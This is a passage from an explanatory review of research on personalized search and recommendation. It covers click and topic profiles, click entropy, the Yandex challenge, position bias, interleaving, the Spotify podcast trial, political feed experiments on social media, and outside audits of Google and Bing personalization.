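In this test, the long-term topic profile raised the score on queries that the user had made before, from 45.7 to 48.0, but lowered it on new ones, from 47.5 to 45.5. The drop occurred even though topic profiles could in principle help with new queries, because they carry interests over from one query to another.

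The methods differ partly in how often they intervene. The method based on past clicks changes the search engine's order only when the user has made the query before. A topic profile scores every result of every query, including the 57% of queries on which people had clicked only the top results and any change could only do harm. In the table, the long-term profile lost 2.7 points over all queries but only 1.4 on those with room for improvement, so the loss must have been larger where the search engine had already put the clicked pages first.

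Topics were also too broad for some queries. Nearly all the results for "free mp3 download" belong to one topic, so a topic profile cannot distinguish between users who prefer different sites. The long-term profile improved as a user's record grew to about 70 past queries, but its effect became unstable beyond 80. Dou and colleagues attribute this instability to noise, since people who search a lot search for many different things, and the profile averaged all their searches instead of selecting those relevant to the current query. They cite an earlier study by Tan and co-workers in which profiles worked best when they used only past searches related to the current one.

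The 2007 researchers also blamed their own implementation, which they called rough, and were surprised to do worse than previous studies. Later work suggests they were right to blame it. Sontag (2012) used a trained classifier to label pages by topic and a probabilistic model to combine those labels with a person's long-term history. *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2012) reports that this approach improved rankings, most of all when two such models were used together. The 2007 result is evidence against averaging everything a person has ever clicked and applying the average to every query, but it is weaker evidence against topic profiles in general.

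### Click entropy, and when to leave the results alone

If personalization helps some queries and harms others, a search engine needs a way to tell them apart. Dou and his co-workers used click entropy, a measure in bits of how widely clicks on one query are spread over different pages:

click entropy = −Σ P(page) × log₂ P(page)

P(page) is the share of all users' clicks for the query that went to that page. If every click goes to one page, the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If half the clicks go to one page and a quarter to each of two others, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Clicks spread evenly over four pages give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits.

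A query such as "Google" has an entropy close to zero, because almost everyone who types it wants the same home page. On queries below 0.5 bits, the best of the five methods improved the score by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. On queries of 2.5 bits or more, equivalent to clicks spread evenly over five or six pages, using the user's past clicks improved the score by 23.7% and using similar users' clicks improved it by 23.4%. The topic methods lowered the score on queries below 1.5 bits. The long-term topic profile raised the score between 1.5 and 2.5 bits but lowered it again above 2.5, and the researchers could not explain why.

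High click entropy is an imperfect sign that people want different results. Suppose two users search for the same thing and each clicks the same four pages. The entropy is 2 bits, yet one list suits both. If instead one user always clicks page A and the other always clicks page B, the entropy is only 1 bit, but separate lists would help.

Using entropy also requires enough click data. A query with n recorded clicks cannot have more than log₂ n bits of entropy, so it takes at least six clicks to reach 2.5 bits. Dou and his co-workers calculated the gains only for queries that at least three people had made. For the great majority of distinct queries in their log, entropy could not have been used to decide whether to personalize.

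Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, compared people's explicit ratings of results with their clicks in large logs. Clicks varied more where ratings varied more, but they also varied for other reasons, including changes in the results, the quality of the results, and the kind of task. They then trained models to predict which queries would benefit from personalization. An excerpt in glinden's blog post *To personalize or not to personalize* (2008) reports that the text of a query alone helped to predict how much clicks would vary, which matters for queries that few people have made before. The most useful features were the query's length, the number of query suggestions offered for it, and whether it contained part of a web address. The average position of clicks also predicted ambiguity well. It rose with both click entropy and the potential for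 personalization, and it should be easier to estimate from a few clicks.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Web Search*, a later version of the MSN study, Dou, Song and colleagues trained a model to predict which queries a given personalization method would improve. Applying the method only to those queries gave better results than applying it to all of them.

Mei and Church (2008), in *Entropy of Search Logs*, used a month of logs from Microsoft's Live search engine to estimate how much any personalization method could gain, averaged over all queries. Given only the query, the uncertainty about which page a person would click was 2.8 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely pages. This figure is the average click entropy, with frequent queries counting for more. Adding the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, reduced the uncertainty to 1.2 bits,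 or between two and three pages.

The estimate is optimistic. If someone at an address made a query once and clicked one page, the log contains no remaining uncertainty about that combination, but the next search may be different. Mei and Church say that the figures are lower bounds and that predicting new searches is harder. They proposed a remedy for thin histories, which was to fall back on groups of users:

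P(page | query, user) = Σ λᵢ × P(page | query, groupᵢ)

The groups range from everyone down to a single address, with intermediate groups of addresses that share their first digits. The weights λᵢ come from the data. Intermediate groups predicted clicks better than either full personalization or none. This fits Mei and Church's example of the query "MSG". People near New York are more likely to mean Madison Square Garden than monosodium glutamate, and a search engine can use their location to interpret the query without individual profiles.

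### Long-term history and the current session

The MSN study found that a mixture of long-term and session topics did less harm than either alone, but it did not show when each was useful. Bennett, White and their co-workers examined this using eight weeks of logs from Bing, Microsoft's later search engine, from July and August 2011. The logs covered about 155,000 users, who averaged 174 queries each. The researchers treated a session as over after 30 minutes without activity.

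To compare the two periods fairly, they computed the same features from each, with a general formula that covers both clicks and topics:

feature = Σ over related past queries [ weight × Σ over that query's results ( similarity to this page × click ) ]

If "related" means the identical query and "similar" means the identical page, the sum is the number of times the user has clicked this page for this query, as in the MSN study's simplest method. If all past queries count as related and similarity means sharing topics, the result is a topic profile. The click term counts a click as satisfied only if the user then clicked nothing else for at least 30 seconds or ended the session, which excludes pages that people opened and left at once.

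The researchers used these features in LambdaMART, a method that learns a ranking by adding up many decision trees, to re-rank the top ten results. They trained it on one set of users and tested it on others. At the first query of a session, nearly all the benefit came from long-term history, since the session had no earlier actions to learn from. As the session went on, long-term history became less useful and recent actions more useful, accounting for half of the gain by the fifth query. A ranker that learned how to weight long-term history and recent actions for each query did better than one that pooled all the history. Giving older queries less weight made no significant difference, so the useful distinction was between the current session and earlier ones.

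The opening queries of a session were also short, common and ambiguous in topic, whereas later ones were longer and more specific. This may be another reason long-term history helped most at the start.

Personalization with all the features changed the measured quality of only about 9% of queries, and session features alone changed about 5%. Bennett and colleagues scored rankings by mean average precision, which for a query with a single satisfied click is one divided by that result's rank. Among the queries whose score changed, the average gain was between 3 and 13 points out of 100, depending on the method and the position in the session. Over all queries, session features added an average of about 0.2 points. For comparison, moving a query's only satisfied click from second place to first adds 50 points to that query's score.

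The study included only regular users, meaning people with at least one satisfied click in each of six consecutive weeks. The researchers left occasional searchers for future work.

### The Yandex challenge

Outside researchers could not check results from Microsoft's private logs, but Yandex gave them data they could study through a public competition. It ran from 11 October 2013 to 10 January 2014, according to KDnuggets' *Yandex Personalized Web Search Challenge* (2013). Yandex released 30 days of searches by 5.7 million users, with 65 million clicks in the training set. To protect privacy, it replaced all queries, words and pages with numbers. Contestants could see that a user had clicked the same page twice but not what the page was about, so they could not classify pages by topic.

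Contestants trained their models on the first 27 days and re-ranked the top ten results for 797,867 queries, one per user, from the last three days. Yandex graded each result 0 if the user did not click it or left quickly, 1 for a medium stay on the page, and 2 for a long stay or the last click of the session. The measure of each ranking was normalized DCG over those ten results.

Volkovs (2015), in *Context Models For Web Search Personalization*, describes the entry that came fourth out of 194. His scores, with the winner's for comparison, were:

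| Ranking | Normalized DCG |
|---|---|
| Yandex's ranking, the same for everyone | 0.791 |
| Re-ranking by the user's past clicks on the same query | 0.798 |
| Fourth place, a blend of about 30 trained models | 0.805 |
| First place, a team from Yandex competing unofficially | 0.807 |

Counting a user's past clicks on the same query achieved about two-fifths of the winner's improvement without machine learning. The rest took over a hundred features and weeks of work. Some of those features described what other people had clicked for the same query, so part of the improvement came from a better ranking for everyone rather than from personal history.

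Here too, some queries lost despite the average gain. Volkovs's best model usually moved only a few results, but it reordered some lists drastically, and normalized DCG fell by more than 0.4 on some queries. A user may remember one absurd list longer than many small improvements. Volkovs suggested that search engines choose which queries to re-rank, or train models to limit the largest loss on any query instead of maximizing the average gain.

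Yoganarasimhan (2020), in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, used the same data to examine which users benefit. Her model reduced the average error in predicting the rank of a click by 9.4% overall, by more than 11% for users with at least 50 past queries, and by 12.5% for those with at least 100. This seems to conflict with the MSN study, where long histories made the topic profile unstable. The likely explanation is that her model learned which parts of a history predicted clicks, while the MSN profile counted every past click. The improvement from doubling the minimum history was small, and she notes that companies can weigh it against the expense of storage and the loss of privacy. Yandex said it used only a few months of history for its own personalized results because preferences change.

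Personalization helped more with queries for which people had clicked many different pages, in line with the findings on click entropy. As in the rating experiments, the gain also depended on the quality of the original ranking, and it was larger when that ranking was poor. For queries whose past clicks had fallen on average at sixth place or lower, the error fell by more than 22%.

The evidence for session profiles was weaker in the Yandex data. In Yoganarasimhan's model, session features contributed only 4% of the gain, and Volkovs found that separating the current session from past ones made no significant difference. Zhou (2015), in *Personalized Web Search*, tried to model how people's intentions change within a session but abandoned the attempt, partly because most sessions had only one or two queries.

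The Bing and Yandex results conflict less than they appear to. Bing's sessions were also short, averaging 2.6 queries, and session features alone gave the smallest overall gain there too. Recent actions helped mainly in long sessions, a benefit hidden by averaging over all queries. Topics could also be used to connect pages within a Bing session, whereas Yandex's pages were numbered, so a click on one hotel site gave no information about other hotel sites. The 4% figure therefore poorly represents someone who spends an hour on a single subject.

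Rankers have since become much more elaborate, but the gains Yandex reports from them are still modest. *Personalized Transformer-based Ranking for e-Commerce at Yandex* (2023) describes one for product recommendations, built on the neural network design behind language models and trained on a year of clicks, purchases and searches. Adding its output to the existing system raised normalized DCG by about 0.7% for products people had already shown interest in and 2% for new ones. Including web searches in the history raised the gain for new products from 1.65% to 2.06%, perhaps because people search for things before they shop for them. Doubling the history from 512 to 1,024 events then helped with familiar products but slightly lowered the gain for new ones, to 1.98%.

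### Clicks favor whatever was ranked high

All these studies treat clicks as a sign of relevance, but clicks favor pages that the search engine had already ranked high. This is called position bias, and Qiu and Cho tried to correct for it. Even a good page counts as irrelevant if nobody scrolled down to it.

Scoring a personalized ranking by logged clicks can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose a person clicks the first result, finds it good enough, and never sees the ninth, which would have suited them better. If a profile moves the ninth result to the top, the clicked page drops to second place, and the value of the click under the MSN study's formula falls from 1 to 0.84.

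This error lowers the scores of methods that bring up pages people have not seen. The topic profiles in the MSN study may therefore have done less harm than their scores suggest, and there may have been room to improve some of the 57% of queries that seemed to leave none. Dou and his co-workers acknowledged the problem but knew of no better way to test at that scale. Position bias can also inflate the score of a profile built from past clicks. A person who clicked a page last week because it ranked high may click it again this week for the same reason, and the log then appears to confirm a preference.

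Counting only long visits does not solve this, because it removes clicks that people regretted but doesn't show what they would have thought of pages they never saw. Volkovs tried to allow for this in training by separating unclicked results above the last click, which the person had probably read and skipped, from results below it, which they had probably never reached. Yet his model did best when he treated both as irrelevant. He suspected that this was because the competition's scoring did the same. If so, the model was learning to match the scoring, including its mistakes.

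The Yandex shopping ranker has a separate component for the effects of the device and the part of the site where a product appeared, which keeps those effects out of its estimate of a person's taste. Such corrections can reduce bias in what a model learns, but they cannot show how people would react to a list nobody has seen. Yoganarasimhan calculated that her rankings would increase clicks on the top result by 3.5%, but warned that the figure could be lower or higher depending on how people responded to personalized results. Measuring that response requires a live test, such as interleaving, which mixes two rankings into one list and compares how often people click each ranking's results.

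## Trials with live users in search and recommendation

A live trial shows a personalized list to people doing their own searches and records how they respond, which ratings and old logs cannot reveal. It is also a harder test to pass, because moving a good result from eighth place to third makes no difference to someone who clicks the first result and leaves, as Matthijs and Radlinski pointed out. A live trial also covers whatever people search for, including the many queries that personalization cannot improve.

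### Splitting users or mixing rankings

The most common live trial is the A/B test, in which a company randomly divides users into two groups, gives one the current ranking and the other a new one, and compares their clicks or purchases. The results are noisy because people differ greatly in how much they click or buy, whatever the ranking. Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) report in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* that these tests typically take several weeks to reach a statistically significant result. One group may be using a worse search engine during those weeks.

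Interleaving removes much of this noise because it compares both rankings on the same person and the same search. Matthijs and Radlinski used team-draft interleaving, named after the way two team captains pick players. The program builds the list in rounds, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each round. The program adds the highest result not yet in the list from that ranking, then from the other.

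Their example of an ambiguous query is "ajax", which can mean a web programming technique, an Amsterdam soccer club or a cleaning product. Suppose the two rankings are:

| Rank | Same for everyone | Personalized for a soccer fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming tutorial | Soccer club |
| 2 | Programming manual | Programming tutorial |
| 3 | Soccer club | Programming manual |
| 4 | Cleaning product | Cleaning product |

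If the first toss goes to the personalized ranking, the soccer club tops the mixed list. The tutorial, the best remaining page in the standard ranking, comes second. If the next toss goes to the standard ranking, it supplies the manual for third place, and the personalized ranking supplies the only page left, the cleaning product. The fan sees all four on what looks like an ordinary results page.

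A click on the club counts for the personalized ranking, and a click on the tutorial counts for the standard one. The ranking with more clicks wins that search, and a tie counts for neither. Both rankings put the cleaning product fourth, so a click on it doesn't show which ranking is better. Over many searches, the coin tosses assign such clicks to each ranking equally often. Position bias also evens out, because each ranking goes first about half the time.

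A simpler version, balanced interleaving, uses one coin toss for the whole list. It can be biased against the kind of change that personalization makes. When a re-ranker moves one page up, every page it passes drops a place. If a click on a shared page counts for whichever ranking placed it higher, the new ranking gets credit for the page that moved up and the old ranking for every page that dropped. Bi and colleagues give the example of an old ranking a1, a2, a3, a4 and a new one a1, x, a2, a3. Random clicks would credit the old ranking three times as often as the new one.

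This bias led to the wrong conclusion in three of ten experiments at Amazon. Bi and colleagues corrected it by dividing each ranking's credit by its share of the positions that can earn credit. In the example, those shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so three random clicks for the old ranking count as 3 ÷ (3/4) = 4, and one for the new ranking counts as 1 ÷ (1/4) = 4. With this correction, interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as random assignment.

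Interleaving shows which ranking's results people prefer to click. Measuring whether a new ranking makes them search more, finish sooner or come back next month requires giving each ranking to a separate group, because everyone in an interleaving test gets the same mixture of both rankings.

### Personalized search in daily use

Teevan and colleagues followed their rating experiments with a trial of their system at Microsoft. For five weeks, 170 employees used a browser plug-in that fetched the top 100 results for each query and re-ranked them using the person's files and browsing. The plug-in showed the top three re-ranked results in a separate area above the ordinary results. Clicks in this area were not directly comparable with clicks on the ordinary results, because the area contained only titles and addresses and sometimes took longer to load. So for 5% of queries, the researchers filled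 it with the top three ordinary results as a baseline.

The employees made 10,312 queries. They clicked in the area on 5.5% of queries when its results were personalized and on 4.3% when they were ordinary. The 4.3% is not a clean baseline because it combines the 5% of queries reserved for comparison with another 31.1% for which the profile held too little to personalize anything. The latter were about subjects less familiar to the person, who might have clicked differently on them whatever the ranking. Only about 500 queries were reserved for comparison, which at a 4.3% click rate would mean about 20 clicks.

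Participants clicked in the area more often as more items in their profile matched the query. The rate was 4.2% with one to five matching items, no better than the baseline, and 7.5% with more than 100. This suggests that rich profiles help, although people may also click more readily on results about subjects they know well. The area was most useful when the result a person wanted was far enough down the ordinary list to require scrolling, and participants then clicked in it 26% of the time.

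Matthijs and Radlinski's trial had fewer participants but a better comparison. Their Firefox add-on, AlterEgo, recorded the web pages that 50 volunteers visited from March to May 2010, an average of about 10,600 visits per person. To avoid collecting private pages, the add-on ignored encrypted sites, and the researchers' server downloaded its own copy of every other page. If the copy's length differed noticeably from that of the page the volunteer had seen, the server discarded the record, on the assumption that the page was behind a login.

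They used this history to build a profile with three parts: a list of weighted words, a count of visits to each page, and a record of past searches and the results clicked. The words came from page titles, the keywords and descriptions that site owners attach to pages, and important phrases that a program extracted from the text. Using the full text of pages did not help, probably because so much of it is unrelated to a person's interests. They scored each of Google's top 50 results by how well its title and summary matched the profile, and gave extra weight to pages the person had visited before and to results that Google had ranked high.

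Six of the volunteers first rated results for 72 queries. Average normalized DCG over the top ten results, and the number of queries that each method improved or worsened, were:

| Ranking | Normalized DCG | Queries improved | Queries worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, the same for everyone | 0.502 | – | – |
| Teevan and colleagues' method, using browsing history only | 0.518 | 44 | 28 |
| User's past clicks on the same query | 0.533 | 13 | 1 |
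| Best version of AlterEgo | 0.573 | 48 | 23 |

AlterEgo's gain of 0.07 is more than three times the 0.02 that Teevan and colleagues had found with a fuller profile. But the test favored personalization. Five of each person's 12 queries were past searches whose results, as they remembered, could have been better. The researchers also picked the best of many combinations of settings using the same ratings they then reported. They knew the chosen version might fit these 72 queries by chance, which was one reason they ran the live trial.

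For two months, 41 of the volunteers searched Google as usual while the add-on mixed Google's ranking with a personalized one. For each query, it chose at random among the three best versions of the system. The version with the highest offline score also did best live, with 955 votes to Google's 624, or 60.5% (p < 0.001). The other two received 55.2% and 52.7% of the votes against Google.

The page that the person clicked ranked higher in the personalized list on 24% of queries, so the profile improved far fewer than 60% of searches. The page had the same rank in both lists on 68% of queries and ranked lower in the personalized list on 8%. Pages that moved up rose by about 3.5 places on average, and those that moved down fell by about 1.4. Most of the reordering took place below the tenth result, where it did little good or harm.

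This is the strongest evidence so far that a long-term profile can help in ordinary searching, and it seems to conflict with Google's statement in 2018 that personalization very rarely improved results. Part of the difference may be that the add-on recorded a person's browsing across all unencrypted sites, including pages reached without a search. About 24% of the queries were repeats, and the system favored pages the person had already visited, so some of the gain probably came from returning people to familiar pages, as in the search logs. The participants were volunteers, most of them probably in the IT industry, and Google's shared ranking may have improved considerably by 2018.

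### Podcasts on Spotify

A recommender has no query to work from, so a profile should matter more there than in search. A profile may also narrow what people choose. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, measured both effects in a two-week experiment in April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None had ever played or followed a podcast on Spotify, and all saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

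The researchers measured the diversity of each person's listening with the click entropy formula, but used natural logarithms and the person's shares of listening in 13 podcast categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who plays comedy and true crime equally scores 0.69. A second measure, overall diversity, is higher when listeners differ more from one another. To calculate it, the researchers took the cosine between each listener's mix of categories and the average mix, subtracted it from 1, squared the result, and averaged over all listeners.

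| Effect of personalization | All plays | From the home screen | From elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Individual diversity, among listeners | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Overall diversity | +6.0% | +14.0% | No significant change |

Personalization worked by attracting new listeners. The share of users who played any podcast rose by 36%, while people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts. Each person listened to a narrower range of categories, but listening differed more from person to person. Smaller changes also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment didn't alter, so the recommendations seem to have influenced what people looked for on their own.

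The fall in individual diversity was measured only among people who listened, and personalization changed who listened, which could bias the comparison. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. When they included everyone, average diversity rose by 21%, because non-listeners score 0 and there were fewer of them with personalization.

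A harder problem is that the diversity measure depends on how many categories each podcast has. It divides each play equally among a podcast's categories, so a single episode scores 1.39 if the podcast has four categories and 0 if it has one. If the neural network recommended more single-category podcasts, measured diversity would fall even if people heard just as many subjects. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from this.

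The effects shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared. This suggests that a few good recommendations don't permanently change what people listen to. But the row of recommendations vanished as soon as someone played or followed any podcast, so most listeners had very little exposure to it.

Earlier field experiments disagreed about narrowing. Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen and co-workers also found a fall in individual diversity, which spread to unpersonalized parts of the website. Lee and Hosanagar found the opposite pattern, with individual diversity steady or slightly higher and overall diversity lower. For example, if four people each play a different podcast, and a recommender then leads them all to play the same two of those podcasts, each person hears two podcasts instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales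 were spread over products, whereas the Spotify study measured categories, so the two results may not conflict.

### Political feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

Podcast categories are a poor measure of political narrowing, the main worry about filter bubbles. The largest trials of political narrowing ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months they found no significant change in political polarization or knowledge, although these users spent much less time on the platforms. The users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate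 friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a companion experiment, tested narrowing more directly by reducing the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This also had no measurable effect on polarization.

These results count against the idea that a personalized feed quickly makes people more extreme, or that switching it off quickly reverses the effect. They are weaker evidence about the effects of using such a feed for years, because participants had used the platforms before the trial and, during it, kept the friends and accounts they had chosen to follow.

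*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, which randomly assigned US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on some current issues in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. This is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties.

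Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report another experiment on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved only those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this had changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The order of a feed can therefore affect attitudes, but this trial tested the effect of hostile posts, which a system could promote or demote without a user profile. The trials of chronological feeds don't isolate the effect of profiles either, because those feeds also remove ranking by general popularity.

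### Systems that learn from clicks they caused

In the Spotify trial, the recommendations were based on data collected before it began and stayed the same throughout. In normal use, a recommender retrains on people's latest choices, which its own recommendations have influenced. Someone with a mild interest in true crime may play a crime podcast because it is on the home screen. The system then records an interest in crime and recommends more of it. After many rounds of retraining, the profile could describe what the system has recommended as much as what the person likes.

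Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop with 100 artificial users. At each step ten new items appear, and each user takes the item with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × expected enjoyment

Position therefore affects users' choices so strongly that they will take the item in tenth place only if it looks more than six times as enjoyable as the first.

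The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that was given how much every user would enjoy every item. They trained each recommender either once (halfway through) or repeatedly (at every step after the first ten). To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had taken by the number at least one of them had taken. Two users who had each taken ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15 = 0.33.

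Recommenders trained only once made similar users slightly more alike than ideal recommendations did, but the effect faded. With repeated training, similar users kept becoming more alike without enjoying their choices more. Randomly paired users also became more alike than under ideal recommendations. Users whose enjoyment fell furthest short of what ideal recommendations would have given them tended to have become most like their nearest neighbor. Those with unusual tastes may therefore lose most, because the system learns patterns that fit other people better.

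The loop works in this simulation partly because of how its users behave. They take one item at every step whether they like it or not, never take the same item twice, and never tire of a subject. Their tastes are also fixed, so the simulation can show a system pushing people away from what they would enjoy most, but not one changing what they enjoy. Its recommenders also treat every choice as a sign of taste, without accounting for which items they had shown the user. When Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this, early results showed more enjoyment and less similarity, which suggests that better training could weaken the loop.

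In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran 400 trials of each recommender. Their numbers differed somewhat, but they also found that users became much more alike with repeated training. The original report did not specify important details, such as whether new items stayed in a user's list after they first appeared, and the team met often to work out what individual sentences meant. The replication makes a programming error in the original less likely, but it relies on the same assumptions about people.

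Spotify's listeners became less alike in the trial, unlike the simulated users, who became more alike. This does not refute the simulation, because the trial's recommender never retrained and its comparison group saw popular podcasts instead of ideal recommendations. Testing the feedback loop would require keeping two groups of users separate for months, with each group's recommender learning only from that group.

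### Engagement and benefit

Chaney and colleagues simulated their users, so they could calculate how much each user enjoyed each item. Researchers running live trials can't do this, so they measure engagement, such as clicks, plays or minutes spent. According to *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), a study of podcast recommendations, companies typically design recommenders to increase engagement, and little research has examined how the choice of engagement measure affects users.

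Engagement is easier to interpret in search than in recommendation. A person who searches for something usually wants to find it, so a click on a personalized result is reasonable evidence that it looked useful. But people can click misleading titles, and someone who finds the answer on the results page may not click at all. With podcasts or a social feed, it is less clear that more engagement is better for the user. The extra plays on Spotify may have introduced people to programs they loved, or taken time from music or sleep. Holtz and colleagues say they did not examine whether personalization left users better off.

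Raising short-term engagement may not even benefit the company. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying subscribers. Those whose listening became more varied had shifted away from the algorithm's recommendations. Curious people may simply be more loyal customers, so this doesn't prove that variety keeps them. But if it does, a recommender that raises plays by 29% in a two-week trial could still lose the company subscribers over the following year.

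## Outside audits: how far search results and feeds differ between people

Few people outside a large platform can run a live trial on its users, but anyone can compare what different people see there. Much of this work began as a test of the filter bubble argument, which Eli Pariser set out in a 2011 book and talk. He warned that personalized filtering closes people off from new ideas. During that year's revolution in Egypt, he asked several friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page of results prominently featured the uprising, while another's had no links to it.

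The argument makes four claims: people who type the same query get different results, the differences follow their beliefs, they do not notice, and their views narrow. Comparing pages of results can test the first two claims, but testing whether views narrow requires changing what people see, as in the trials on Facebook and X. The claim that people do not notice is plausible, because search engines rarely labeled personalized results and someone who sees only one page has nothing to compare it with.

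Informal tests soon produced conflicting results. The journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people with different political views search for terms such as "Obamacare" and found only minor differences that seemed unrelated to ideology. Neither Weisberg nor Pariser could separate the effect of personalization from other reasons two searches may return different pages.

### Matched accounts and a control pair

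Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, extended a 2013 paper on this problem and listed several sources of noise. A search engine constantly updates its index, its data centers hold slightly different copies, and it tests new rankings on some users. A search can also affect the results of the next one. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the results included stores in Hawaii. This carry-over disappeared after about ten minutes.

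Their audit used accounts that were identical except for one trait. All the accounts made the same search at the same moment, through the same data center and from neighboring network addresses, then waited 11 minutes before the next one. Each experiment also included a duplicate account. To test the effect of gender, for example, they created one male account, one listed as "other" and two female ones. Any difference between the two female accounts' results is noise, so the male account's results are evidence of personalization only if they differ from the female accounts' results by more than that.

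They compared lists in two ways. The Jaccard index is the measure of overlap from the recommender simulations, here the number of results on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Kendall's tau compares their order:

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Two lists of ten results that share nine have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. If the lists contain the same ten results but the top two have changed places, the Jaccard index is 1. Kendall's tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, because one of the 45 pairs is reversed. It would also be 0.96 if the ninth and tenth results had changed places, which few searchers would notice. Some later audits therefore used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

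RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × (share of the top d results that both lists contain)

The sum runs over every depth d, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few results. With p = 0.938, a value chosen in one audit to match how often people click at each rank, swapping the top two results lowers the score from 1 to 0.938, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.996.

### What changed the results on Google and Bing

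Hannák and her co-workers first measured how much personalization real users received. They paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run 80 searches through a server, which repeated each search at the same moment from two nearly new accounts. Beyond the differences that appeared even between the two new accounts, 11.7% of the real users' results differed on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Results near the top differed less than those further down. On Google, the queries whose results varied most included the names of store chains, such as "gap" and "home depot", and those whose results varied least included "what is gout". The researchers found that most of the differences in the most personalized Google results came from location.

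To find out which traits mattered, they created artificial accounts that made the same 120 searches every day for 30 days:

| What differed between accounts | Effect on Google | Effect on Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Same results in a different order | Different results and order |
| Location, across ten US states | Average Jaccard index of 0.91 | Average Jaccard index of 0.87 |
| Browser and operating system | None beyond noise | None beyond noise |
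| Age and gender given in the account | None beyond noise | None beyond noise |
| Past searches, with or without clicks | None beyond noise | None beyond noise |
| Pages visited on other websites | None beyond noise | Not tested |

An average Jaccard index of 0.91 is equivalent to one different result on every second page. In the login and location experiments, the first result changed on only 5% of Google's pages and 3% of Bing's, usually by swapping places with the second.

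The researchers were surprised to find no effect from an account's history, since Google had said publicly that it used past searches. They had built the histories from websites popular with particular groups, such as people over 65 or people earning more than $150,000. They suspected these histories were too varied for a search engine to interpret, so they tested a much simpler signal. Ten accounts on each search engine made news searches 24 times a day, and each always clicked its own assigned news site when it appeared. After 30 days, the assigned sites ranked almost exactly where they did for an account that clicked nothing.

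The researchers suggested that history might affect results only through carry-over from one search to the next. This independently supports Google's 2018 account of the little personalization that remained. The audit also suggests that the long-term profile already had little effect on many searches in 2012 and 2013, when the researchers collected their data.

An audit of this kind can detect personalization but cannot prove that there is none. A month of scripted searches does not closely reproduce years of someone using Google. In the search logs, much of the benefit of a profile came from returning people to pages they had visited before. Most of the artificial histories had little to do with the 120 test queries, so the audit could easily have missed this effect. The test with assigned news sites is harder to dismiss because the accounts kept repeating the same six queries and choosing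 the same site.

### Audits of political searches

Politics was the most personalized query category in that audit, on both Google and Bing. But larger differences between people's results do not show that each person got results they agreed with.

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, studied 187 recruited users in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The users' browsers searched for 21 political terms and the suggestions Google offered for each. Each search ran simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window, which does not use existing cookies. The researchers measured personalization as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two results pages.

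Personalization was fairly low overall and 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account. It did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but it varied with people's ratings of Trump. Contrary to the filter bubble argument, people with only mildly positive or negative opinions of him received the most. The study did not use a second incognito window to measure noise, so actual personalization may have been even lower. An incognito window still reveals the user's location, so the comparison leaves out differences between places.

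DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, reported a much more alarming result in 2018. It said that most participants in its own test saw Google results that no other participant saw, even when logged out and using private windows. DuckDuckGo competes with Google on privacy, so it had an interest in this finding. Google replied that the test wrongly treated any difference between results as personalization. Google had an interest too, but its objection is fair, and answering it requires a control pair.

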